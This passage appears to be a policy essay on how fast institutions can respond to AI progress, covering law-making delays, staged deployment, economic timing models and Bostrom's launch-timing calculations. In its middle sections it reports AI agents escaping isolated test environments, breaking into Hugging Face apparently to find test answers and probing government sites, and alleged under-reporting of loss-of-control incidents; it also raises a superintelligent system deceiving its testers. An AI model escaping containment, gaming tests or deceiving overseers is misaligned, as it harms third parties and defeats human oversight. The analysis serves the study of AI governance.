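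If the doubling time falls from seven months to four, an institution must cut its response time by 43% to respond within the same number of doublings. The EU would have to go from 39 months to 22, which is how long New York took for a narrower law.

A 120-fold increase in AI's time horizon while the EU was legislating does not mean a 120-fold increase in ability, let alone in risk. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. About three of the seven doublings during the EU's negotiations fall in this easier range.

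Risk also depends on what a task allows someone to do. AI systems with horizons of 9 seconds or 18 minutes could not carry out a complex attack by themselves, so the seven doublings between those horizons may have added little catastrophic risk. A single later doubling might add much more if it lets AI complete such an attack. Wide access and poor security can also make a system more dangerous even if its horizon stays the same. The number of doublings still shows how much AI may change before a law takes effect, and lawmakers who ignore it may write rules for systems no longer in use.

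### The pacing problem

Legal scholars call law's tendency to fall behind technology the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, a law professor, attributed it to two causes in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, a 2011 book he edited with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. Many laws assume that technology will stay much as it was when legislators wrote them, and legislatures, agencies and courts are becoming slower to change those laws.

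Acting early is only a partial solution. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a technology is easiest to change when it is new, but that people don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits have formed around it, and it is hard to change. Faster progress makes this dilemma worse if a technology becomes entrenched sooner while its harms take just as long to appear, but eases it if the harms also appear sooner.

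Critics doubt that law and technology are in a general race. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), Lyria Bennett Moses separated several problems that the image of a race lumps together. A new technology may need a special rule, or it may make an existing rule unclear, too broad or too narrow, or obsolete. But very often none of these problems arises and existing law works as intended, as when fraud law applies to someone who uses AI to commit fraud.

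The critics are persuasive about ordinary harms, since a court can apply an old rule to a new case and order compensation. But compensation is no use after a catastrophe that leaves nobody to pay or receive it, and a company that caused a pandemic couldn't afford the damages. To prevent such catastrophes, the law has to change what developers do beforehand, and few older laws require a company to test whether its software could help someone make a weapon. Marchant's worry therefore applies more strongly to catastrophic risk than to technology in general.

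### When is a response too slow?

One way to state the pacing problem precisely is to compare two intervals. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write the condition as

τ_capability < τ_response,

where τ_capability is the typical time between important changes to the AI systems in use, and τ_response is the time needed to assess a change and put an adequate response in place. If important changes arrive every 6 months and a response takes 39, the condition clearly holds.

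Protection is not necessarily falling further behind, because existing restrictions may already cover a change, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out. The EU, for example, presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses a systemic risk, and applies stricter rules to it. A developer that releases a larger model next year will come under the same rules without a new law.

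Whether a legislature can keep up therefore depends on the time between changes that existing rules cannot handle. If important changes arrive every 6 months and one in ten needs new legislation, the legislature has to act once every 60 months, so one that takes 39 months per law can avoid a backlog. If one in three needs new legislation, the interval is 18 months, and a legislature that handles one law at a time will fall behind. Even without a backlog, each change that needs a new law goes without adequate rules for 39 months, which could be long enough for a catastrophe.

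Developers can also hold a system back until the response is ready, as OpenAI did for some of its work in 2026. A slow response then delays the release and costs money, but it doesn't have to leave people exposed. This works only if developers recognise the danger before release and accept the delay, and if the system isn't already dangerous inside the company.

Sienicki and Sienicki also define a gap between AI's capabilities and society's capacity to control them, but they stress that nobody has a common scale for the two. Even with a common scale, knowing whether the gap is growing or shrinking wouldn't tell us whether people are safe, because that depends on whether existing safeguards can cope with the gap at its current size. It is therefore more useful to ask whether a particular safeguard is adequate for a particular danger than whether institutions in general are keeping up with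 AI.

### Faster ways to respond

A new law is among the slowest responses available. Governments have reacted to AI much faster when they could use powers they already had.

| Type of response | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| New legislation | EU AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 39 months |
| Emergency-type powers | US order that developers report on their most powerful models, after ChatGPT's release | 11 months |
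| Standing agency | US export controls revised after Nvidia designed a chip to fit the old limits | About 11 months |
| General rules written in advance | Italy's order against ChatGPT under data protection law, after its release | 4 months |

The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, gives the president emergency-type powers to direct industry for national defence. In October 2023, President Biden used it in an executive order that required developers to tell the government about their largest training runs and safety test results. He could impose the requirement quickly because Congress didn't have to vote on it, but that also made it easy to remove. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Emergency powers are therefore more useful for a short crisis than for a danger that lasts years. These powers also bypass normal debate, so governments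 can misuse them.

A standing agency is better suited than a legislature to making repeated corrections. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. The next month, news emerged that Nvidia was selling a modified chip just below the limit, and the department tightened the rule in October 2023. With a doubling time of four months, that eleven-month delay allows nearly three doublings, but a new act of Congress would probably have taken much longer. An agency needs authority as well as expertise. The UK's AI Security Institute updated its estimate of how fast AI hacking was improving within three months, but it has no legal power to stop a company from releasing a model.

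General rules can be faster still, because they are already in force when the technology appears. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, using a European law that had applied since 2018. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country and restored it about a month later, after adding privacy information and a way for users to object to the use of their data. But these were modest remedies for a familiar problem. A general duty to prevent catastrophe would be harder to enforce, because regulators and companies would first have to agree on what it required.

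Legislators can also agree in advance on a procedure for changing a rule. Under the Montreal Protocol, member countries can tighten the timetable for a chemical already on its list, by a vote if necessary. The change binds every member six months after formal notice, without each parliament having to ratify it. In 1990, the members replaced the planned halving of the main CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for richer countries. Adding a new group of chemicals is slower. Members agreed to add some of the CFCs' replacements in October 2016, and the amendment took effect in January 2019.

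The EU AI Act contains a similar mechanism. The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold on its own, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within three months, a period they can extend to six. Even counting the time the Commission needs to prepare the change, this could be several times faster than passing a new law. It will be fast enough only if the Commission notices the need early and chooses to act.

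A government can shorten its response time by giving an agency clear powers and agreeing in advance on what would trigger stricter rules. This preparation takes years, so if dangerous AI arrives earlier, there may be too little time for it. A government that finishes preparing in time can tolerate shorter gaps between AI milestones afterwards.

### AI as an aid to government

AI might also speed up government work directly, and some evidence suggests that it does so for individual tasks. The UK government used an AI tool called Consult to sort more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry into themes. The tool took about two hours and cost £240, and experts spent another 22 hours checking the results. Sorting the responses by hand could have taken officials months.

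Evidence on office work as a whole is weaker. In late 2024, 20,000 British civil servants tried Microsoft's Copilot assistant for three months and, by their own estimate, saved an average of 26 minutes a day. The government didn't measure whether decisions came sooner. The Department for Business and Trade ran its own trial over the same months and found no robust evidence that the time savings made staff more productive.

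Some officials hope for much larger gains. In *Government by AI?* (2026), ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to draft regulations and wanted to go from an idea to a complete draft in 30 days. Some staff feared that errors in the drafts could lead to injuries or deaths. A quickly drafted rule also still has to go through the later steps, including White House review, public comment and often a court challenge.

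The EU AI Act shows how much of the total time those other steps can take. The member states' governments took about 19 months to agree on a common position, and the European Parliament adopted its own 6 months later. The two sides then negotiated for another 6 months, and final drafting, votes and publication took the remaining 8 or so of the 39 months. If a quarter of the 39 months went on reading and writing, and AI had eliminated that time, the law would still have taken 29 months. To offset a fall in the doubling time from seven months to four, it would have had to take only 22.

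AI can also create more work for the institutions it is supposed to help. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal internet regulations, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. The people responsible used fairly simple software, but language models can write varied, human-sounding comments, so officials may need AI just to find the genuine ones.

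## Does early exposure to AI bring earlier safeguards?

Governments signed a treaty to limit CFCs only after scientists found severe ozone loss over Antarctica, although chemists had warned of the danger more than a decade earlier. People often act on what they have seen rather than on what experts predict, and AI developers cite this as a reason to release AI early and in steps. If the public encounters weaker systems first, institutions can start work on safeguards before dangerous systems arrive, though each safeguard may take just as long to build.

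### The case for gradual deployment

OpenAI calls this policy iterative deployment. It wrote in its 2023 essay on AGI that a gradual transition lets people work out what they want while the stakes are still fairly low. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that when the company expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, it treated early systems with great caution and at first held back GPT-2, its 2019 language model. Now that it expects steady improvement, it thinks the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) quotes Altman as saying that the only way to deal with AI's risks properly is to "ship product and learn".

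Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, adds that society needs time to come to terms with each new level of AI. This supports long gaps between milestones as much as it supports early release. If a company releases every system promptly but brings out a much stronger one three months later, people see each system early but have little time to respond before the next one arrives.

Releasing a system early is also different from building it early, though the two are connected because sales pay for research. In the worked example near the start, danger begins at level 4 and institutions are ready 5 years after the first sign of it. If technology advances by 1 unit a year and the first sign comes at level 2, the danger lasts 3 years. If early release lets people see the first sign at level 1, institutions are ready in year 6 and the danger lasts 2 years. But if the income from early release also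 speeds up progress by half, the danger lasts 3 years again, with more powerful systems in use. Any larger increase in speed makes the dangerous period longer than it would be without early release.

The argument also depends on harms appearing while they are still small. Many harms do, including fraud and bad medical advice, but some dangers have no small version. For example, a system not quite capable enough to help someone make a pathogen causes no visible harm, but a slightly more capable one could cause a catastrophe.

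The lessons must also carry over to stronger systems. OpenAI concedes that what it learns from earlier models is "useful but not definitive" for later ones. For example, testers learn little about how to catch a system that can deceive them by studying one that is too weak to do so.

Finally, early exposure helps only if somebody acts on the lessons. According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, criticised the company's account because he thinks it encourages OpenAI to release a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Under that standard, the company might not act on early signs of harm, which are usually ambiguous.

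### Learning by waiting

Economists have studied a similar problem, in which nobody yet knows whether a new technology is dangerous. Their advice depends mainly on how people find out whether it is.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that people learn whether a technology is dangerous just by waiting. In their main example, there is a 20% chance that the technology has seriously harmful uses. If it does, the harm comes to light after 20 years on average, regardless of how many people use the technology. Each year without evidence of harm therefore lowers the estimated chance that the technology is dangerous, from 20% at the start to about 13% after 10 years and 8% after 20.

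When harm comes to light, half of the industries using the technology can't switch back and are stuck with damage worth between one and five times what they produce with it. A planner acting for everyone would therefore introduce it first in the industries where the possible damage is smallest. Full adoption would take about 40 years if the new technology improved by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%.

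If the technology improved by 3.8% a year, full adoption would take almost 60 years. Faster progress justifies slower adoption in this case because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Rapid growth also puts more of the technology's benefits in the distant future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. In industries where the possible damage is smaller than the output, faster progress instead justifies wider adoption.

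These periods depend heavily on the assumed 20-year wait for bad news, and AI's dangers may become apparent much sooner. The model also takes the speed of technological progress as given and addresses only how quickly people should adopt new technology. It supports caution in using AI that improves quickly, but it doesn't show whether developers should improve it more slowly.

In this model, private companies would adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping it out of the most dangerous uses until society is more confident that it is safe.

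### Learning by use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that people learn nothing by waiting if AI's harms appear only in use. In his two-period model, if AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of people who use it.

Suppose that using AI everywhere brings a benefit of 1 in each period, but there is a 25% chance that it is harmful, in which case the harm is 4. The expected harm in the first period equals the benefit. If the planner can withdraw AI later, the best choice is to release it to everyone, because the benefits continue if it proves harmless and the planner can withdraw it if it doesn't. If the planner gives the second period nine-tenths of the weight of the first, a full release is worthwhile even with a 39% chance of harm.

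In Gans's model, if nobody can withdraw AI once it is in use, the planner should release it to only half of the people. A wider release would reveal more but leave more people stuck with the harm. The figure of one half follows from Gans's payoff equations, which don't quite match two of the formulas printed in his January 2024 draft.

Whether a developer can withdraw an AI system depends on how they release it. A company that offers a model only through its own website can switch it off. But if the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone can keep a copy for good.

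Guerreiro and colleagues consider what they call beta testing, in which a developer releases the system to a small group and uses the results to decide whether to release it to everyone. How much a small test reveals depends on the danger. Suppose a test includes 1% of the users needed to be certain of the answer. With one setting of their formula, it has a 10% chance of revealing anything, and with another, the chance is 63%. The test also loses its value if the developer can't withdraw the system afterwards.

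Economists once found it implausible that a company would hold back a product to learn about its dangers to society. Then, in April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a restricted release of Claude Mythos meant to reveal risks before wider use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this kind of staged release as one layer of protection among several, since no single layer is fully reliable.

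Developers may still test too little. In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, developers ignore most of the harm to other people and are more optimistic than society about how much harm there will be. A tax on the damage doesn't fully correct this, because an optimistic developer expects to pay little. A tax adjusted for the developer's optimism would work, but the developer could pay less by pretending to be worried.

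Guerreiro and colleagues propose approval in two stages. The regulator first decides whether a system needs a limited test, then uses the results to decide whether the developer may release it widely. This works even if the regulator doesn't know what the developer believes, but the regulator must see the test results. In their model, the results are public, but in practice the developer usually sees them first and may be the only one who does.

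### An adaptive speed limit

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by use with learning by waiting. In the model, a company chooses how far to take a technology in each period and can never return to a lower level. It learns both by going further and by waiting where it is, and it may know more than the regulator. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule that gives society the best worst-case outcome across everything the company might know.

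One proposal is an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator uses only its own information to decide how far it would advance the technology if it were in control, and forbids the company to go further. The limit changes as the regulator learns more. For example, it might let a technology rise from level 4 to level 6 next year if nothing goes wrong, but allow no increase after a serious incident. The company may always go more slowly.

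The rule works because the company is more willing to take risks than society is, since it bears less of the harm or takes more of the gain. If such a company chooses to stop at level 5 when it could go to 6, it has probably seen something worrying or expects to learn something important soon. A more cautious society would then want to stop too. The regulator therefore only has to prevent the company from going too fast, and doesn't need to find out why it slowed down. The regulator will still want to apply the limit when the time comes, so it doesn't have to commit to it in advance.

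The limit matters because the company can't undo its progress. If it stays at level 4 for another year, it can still stop there if bad news arrives, but it goes that year without the benefits of the higher level. If progress were reversible, the company might instead jump to level 10 and return to level 4 after discovering a danger.

In this basic version, waiting can reveal a danger but not reduce it. Koh and Sanguanmoo also extend the model to let people use the time to develop protections, such as vaccines, laws or better safety methods. A dangerous technology can then become safe, though perhaps more slowly at higher levels of technology, where harms may be harder to prevent. The best rule is still an adaptive speed limit, but the regulator has to account for this second benefit of waiting when setting it.

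Suppose a technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and that if it is, researchers have a 20% chance each year of making it safe. After three years at the same level of technology, the chance of danger is about 10%, even if nobody has learned anything about whether it was dangerous to begin with. If researchers had only a 10% chance each year at a higher level, the chance of danger after three years would be about 15%.

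Koh and Sanguanmoo acknowledge that the theory doesn't settle where the limit should be, who should set it or how to enforce it. They also thought a 2023 call to pause large AI experiments looked premature in hindsight, because the more powerful systems developed since then had not caused significant harm. Their paper is dated 2 June 2026, about five weeks before agents from OpenAI broke into another company's systems.

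### From intrusion to accord

The other company was Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. During tests of hacking ability in July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Investigators traced their activity from 9 to 13 July, including about two and a half days inside Hugging Face, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The agents seemed to be looking for answers to the test. Hugging Face said the agents had opened five customer datasets and that its other customer services were unaffected.

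Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. On 21 July, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had caused it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report and METR published an independent investigation.

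After the intrusion, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September, according to SDP Noticias' *California demanda a OpenAI por ciberataque de agentes de IA*. Senator Josh Hawley opened another that month. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, was also investigating several AI companies. But its probe began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the intrusion, according to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026), so the disclosure can't have prompted it.

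On 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, another agent escaped its isolated environment during a training run. California alleges that OpenAI noticed within minutes but the run continued for two more hours before people intervened. If this is right, OpenAI had become good at noticing such behaviour but still had no automatic way to stop it. Within days, the company paused other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, according to the Associated Press (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, 2026).

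On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on the safety of very advanced AI. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, but the accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

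The accord came 82 days after the first recorded activity in the Hugging Face intrusion, whereas new laws on AI have taken years. By contrast, OpenAI's agents gained access to a system of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, and the Australian government did not learn of it until 10 September, 84 days later. In about the same time, the Hugging Face intrusion had led to a public disclosure, a pause in training, several investigations and an agreement at the White House.

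The difference suggests that exposure speeds up a response only if the harm becomes known. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and announced it within a week. If someone had reported the Medicare case within two weeks, the warning would have come before the agents reached Hugging Face. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by about 60% in 84 days.

Other incidents may have stayed hidden for longer. In November, California sued OpenAI in a complaint that cites incidents involving Australian government websites. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 cases. No court has tested these claims, and the larger figure doesn't mean 80 successful attacks. But if that figure is accurate, the public knew about only around a third of the incidents it could have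 learned from.

### What OpenAI learned

OpenAI had its own warning before July, described in its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). A model designed to work alone for long periods behaved in unwanted ways that earlier tests had missed. Only some employees had access, and OpenAI was monitoring the model. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better and built a monitor that could stop the model's work. Some weeks after restoring limited access, OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

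A small release exposed a problem and led to a better safeguard, which is good evidence for gradual deployment. OpenAI published the account on 20 July to make that point. The next day, it acknowledged that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

Monitoring employees' use of one model did not make it safe for OpenAI to test others without the usual safeguards. In its technical report on the intrusion, OpenAI states that it had switched off some safeguards for the hacking tests to measure what the models could really do. It also describes unexpected behaviour by its agents in May and early July.

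The intrusion also shows a limit of the public release argument. OpenAI had not released the model mainly responsible, so the public could not have learned from a weaker form of the harm by using it. Delaying the model's release would not have prevented the intrusion; OpenAI would have had to build the model later or test it more safely.

People may notice a harm before they understand its cause. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company at first treated the intrusion mainly as a security problem, but later concluded that the models had turned to misaligned methods to solve difficult tasks. The two explanations call for different safeguards. Stronger isolation may keep an agent away from other companies' computers, but it doesn't change the agent's willingness to break rules, which will matter again when people give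 it wider access.

Hugging Face discovered only during a real attack that a safeguard against attackers could also hinder a defender. According to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf said that safety restrictions on commercial AI models kept the company from using them to analyse the attack. It had to use an open model, which it could adapt and run on its own machines.

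### Announcements and working safeguards

By early December, some responses had changed how companies operated, while others were still promises. On 3 December, administration officials met the companies that had signed the accord and set dates for its main steps, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

| Response | Position on 3 December 2026 |
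|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pauses | Took effect quickly, but OpenAI decides when they end |
| Stronger isolation and monitoring at OpenAI | In use, according to OpenAI, though another agent got out in September |
| OpenAI's system for disclosing misaligned behaviour | Set up, according to OpenAI |
| Internal safety teams and external auditors under the accord | Due by 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum standards for internal controls under the accord | Due by 31 January 2027 |
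| Reviews by independent board committees | Companies aim to hold them by 31 January 2027 |
| Court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices | Requested by California in November |

Only the first three responses could already have reduced the danger, and all three depended on OpenAI. The accord came 82 days after the intrusion began, but its minimum standards will not arrive until day 206, even if every company is on time. A company can also meet the deadline with weak standards, or hire an auditor who finds little.

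Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the auditing arrangements and asks who will check the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so it would benefit from stricter requirements, but the question is fair. Auditors may hesitate to report serious faults if the companies they audit choose and pay them.

The accord may also lapse. It doesn't let the government punish a company that stops complying, and AI companies have already weakened earlier promises to pause. The White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Binding commitments would be harder to abandon, but an order or law would take more time, and a later government could repeal it.

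### Would a later start have been worse?

Repeated incidents could make people less cautious. Altman now calls the worry about GPT-2 misplaced, and each release that passes without disaster makes the next warning easier to dismiss. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, it is reasonable to grow more confident as years pass without disaster, because people are learning about the dangers of a single technology, but AI keeps changing. If each generation of systems brought new dangers, a good record with the last one would justify only limited confidence in the next.

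The events of 2026 don't yet show this kind of fatigue. OpenAI's second pause covered more of its work than the first, and California went from an investigation to a lawsuit. But these reactions came within five months of the intrusion, so a better test will be how companies and governments respond to the tenth serious incident, when journalists may no longer treat it as major news.

Researchers also cannot observe what would have happened if AI had arrived later. If agents with the same abilities had first appeared in 2029, companies might by then have built safer test environments, and governments might have required prompt incident reports. But without a warning like the one in July 2026, they might have done neither. There is evidence that a visible incident can bring a quick response, but not that the response came earlier, relative to the arrival of catastrophic capabilities, than it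 would have if AI had arrived later.

Slower progress would help in either case, because the same incident and response would leave companies with a smaller change in AI to prepare for. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, it will more than triple in the 206 days between the start of the intrusion and the deadline for minimum standards. At the older rate of doubling every seven months, it would about double.

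## At which stage is delay worth most?

Developers and governments can probably delay AI for only a limited time, so the timing matters. A year's delay early on gives institutions more time to prepare, while the same delay near the end gives researchers more time to study the system they are worried about.

### One risky step

The simplest version of the problem has one dangerous step and no rivals. In 2021, Damon Binder published a model in which humanity can launch a superintelligent system, meaning AI far more capable than people, whenever it likes. The launch carries transition risk, because humanity is safe for good if the system does what its makers intend, but everyone dies if it doesn't. Until the launch, humanity faces a background hazard rate from other causes, such as nuclear war, so waiting adds state risk.

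Let λ be the background hazard rate and p(t) the chance that a launch at time t succeeds. The chance of a good outcome is then

W(t) = e^(−λt) × p(t).

The first factor is the chance of surviving until the launch. A little more waiting lowers it by a proportion λ a year and raises the second factor by a proportion p′/p a year, where p′ is the speed at which p rises. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as

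p′(t) / p(t) > λ,

and the best time to launch is when the two sides are equal.

Suppose that safety research makes the risk of the step, q = 1 − p, fall at a steady rate r. The chance of success then rises by r × q a year. Setting r × q / (1 − q) equal to λ gives the highest risk worth accepting:

q* = λ / (λ + r).

Suppose the risk from advanced AI starts at 10% and falls at a rate r of 10% a year while humanity waits. If the background hazard rate is 0.1% a year, humanity should wait about 23 years, until the risk falls to a threshold q* of about 1%. If the background hazard rate is 1% a year, q* is about 9%, and the wait is only about one year.

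Misjudging the background hazard rate can lead to a bad decision about whether to wait. If the rate is 0.1% a year, waiting 23 years raises the chance of a good outcome from 90% to 97%. If it is 1%, the same wait lowers that chance to 79%. How long to wait also depends on whose survival counts. A government that fears losing a war faces a higher hazard rate than humanity as a whole, so it may rationally launch a system that humanity should hold back.

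### Counting the people alive today

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies similar reasoning to individual deaths. He takes a person-affecting perspective, which here counts only the interests of people who already exist. About 170,000 of them die every day, and superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them. Bostrom therefore compares launching superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die.

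His first calculation allows only two choices, launching now or never. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

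Once waiting is possible, the limit falls sharply. Let m₀ be the present death rate, 1/40 or 2.5% a year, and m₁ the death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 a year. The highest risk worth accepting is then

q* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

This is Binder's rule with the ordinary death rate in place of the extinction rate, apart from the small term m₁. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, q* is about 19%, compared with about 1% in the first example above. Almost all of the difference comes from counting individual deaths instead of the loss of humanity's future.

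The table gives some of the best waiting times in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, before Bostrom adds further adjustments.

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait | Never launch |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
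| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Long waits make sense only when the initial risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate or slow pace. If research is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is extremely slow, people die while waiting for little reduction in risk.

The best wait can be much longer when Bostrom discounts the future by 3% a year. At that rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, against 18 for an ordinary life expectancy of 40. With no prospect of safety progress, launching is then worthwhile only if the risk is below about 44%, so at 50% the best choice is never to launch. If research cuts the risk by 0.1% a year, the best wait is 142 years for an initial risk of 50% and 825 years for one of 99%. An 825-year wait is effectively a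 decision not to launch, because at the model's constant death rate fewer than ten of the people alive today would survive it.

Bostrom's next adjustments shorten many of these waits. He assumes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good, and that extra years matter somewhat less to people who already expect many. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait for the interests he counts is 8.4 years, and the launch still has a 21% chance of killing everyone. If it falls by 1% a year, the best wait is 4.4 years and the remaining risk is 48%.

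### A pause once the system exists

Safety research may not advance at a constant pace, so Bostrom divides the wait into the time until AGI is available and a deliberate pause before its full release. During the first period, researchers can study only weaker systems and develop methods they hope will carry over to AGI. During the pause, they can examine how the real system fails, add controls and perhaps use its abilities to speed up their work. He calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall".

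He assumes the burst fades as researchers solve the easier problems. In his examples, research reduces risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause and 25% a year for the following year. The rate then falls to 5% or 10% a year for five years and 2% a year after that.

Under these assumptions, the first 1.3 years of a pause cut the risk by about 48%. If research before AGI reduces risk by 5% a year, an extra 1.3 years of that research cuts it by only 6%. This is the argument for delaying late, and it depends on what researchers can learn from the actual system.

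The next table shows Bostrom's best pauses after AGI becomes available, when research reduces risk by 5% a year both before AGI and in the five-year stage. The column headings give the risk from launching before any further safety work.

| Time until AGI | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 years | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 5.7 years |
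| 10 years | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 years | No pause | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

Many of the answers are exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which are the points at which Bostrom assumed that progress would slow. The table therefore supports pausing for as long as research is unusually productive, but it is poor evidence that that productive period will last 1.3 years.

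Bostrom also considers a case where the decision-maker can speed up the arrival of AGI. If AGI would normally take ten years and the initial risk is 50%, the best plan in his model is to reach AGI immediately, then pause for 1.3 years before launching it. He sums up the general approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Applying his assumed rates to this case gives the following chances of catastrophe at launch.

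| | No pause | Pause of 1.3 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI after 10 years | 30% | 16% |
| AGI now | 50% | 26% |

Getting to AGI sooner raises the chance of catastrophe in both columns, because society has ten fewer years to do safety research beforehand. The plan still does best in Bostrom's model because it prevents ten years of ordinary deaths among existing people and gives them a better life sooner. That result is therefore a poor reason to choose the plan if the only aim is to make the transition safer.

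If the launch date is fixed, the burst of safety progress at the start of a pause can make it safer to develop AGI somewhat sooner. Suppose launch will come in five years whatever happens. If AGI becomes available only at the end, research cuts the risk by 23%. If AGI arrives after 3.7 years, leaving 1.3 for a pause, the reduction is 57%. Developing AGI any earlier doesn't help. Even if it arrived today, allowing a five-year pause, the reduction would still be 57%, because research returns to its old pace after the first 1.3 years.

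### Letting test results set the date

The calculations so far assume that people know how dangerous the system is. Bostrom also considers a decision-maker who doesn't know, and who starts out thinking that Bostrom's seven risk levels, from 1% to 99%, are equally likely. Each time research has cut the risk by another fifth, the system takes a test. Its chance of failing equals its current risk, so a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe has an 80% chance of passing.

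Even these weak tests help, because decision-makers can release a system sooner if it seems safe and hold it back if it keeps failing. When AGI is five years away and research advances by 5% a year before it arrives, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. When AGI is available immediately and research is faster in the five-year stage, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%. In both cases decision-makers do better than they would with a fixed date.

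### What the answer depends on

The best length for a pause depends most on whether only existing people count. If they do, AGI is available now, the initial risk is 50%, and research follows the schedule in the second table, Bostrom's best pause is 1.3 years. If the aim is instead to give humanity the best chance of survival, with a background extinction rate of 0.1% a year, Binder's rule gives a wait of about 78 years, or about 33 years if the initial risk is 20%. Much of the wait falls in the final stage, when research reduces risk by only 2% a year.

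The size of the gain in lifespan also matters, but only up to a point. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, with an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait is about 8 months if superintelligence raises life expectancy to 1,400 years, and about 11 years if it raises it to only 60. Using a figure larger than 1,400, which some readers called arbitrary, would change little. Even if a successful launch ended death altogether, the highest acceptable risk would rise only from 18.6% to 19.2%, because waiting would still improve the odds of reaching that future.

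The burst of progress has some support from the Anthropic experiments described earlier, in which AI agents quickly repaired faults that people already knew how to test for. But if a superintelligent system could deceive its testers, the apparent risk might fall quickly during the pause while the real risk hardly changed. Its developers could then end the pause and launch it, confident that it was safe, with disastrous results.

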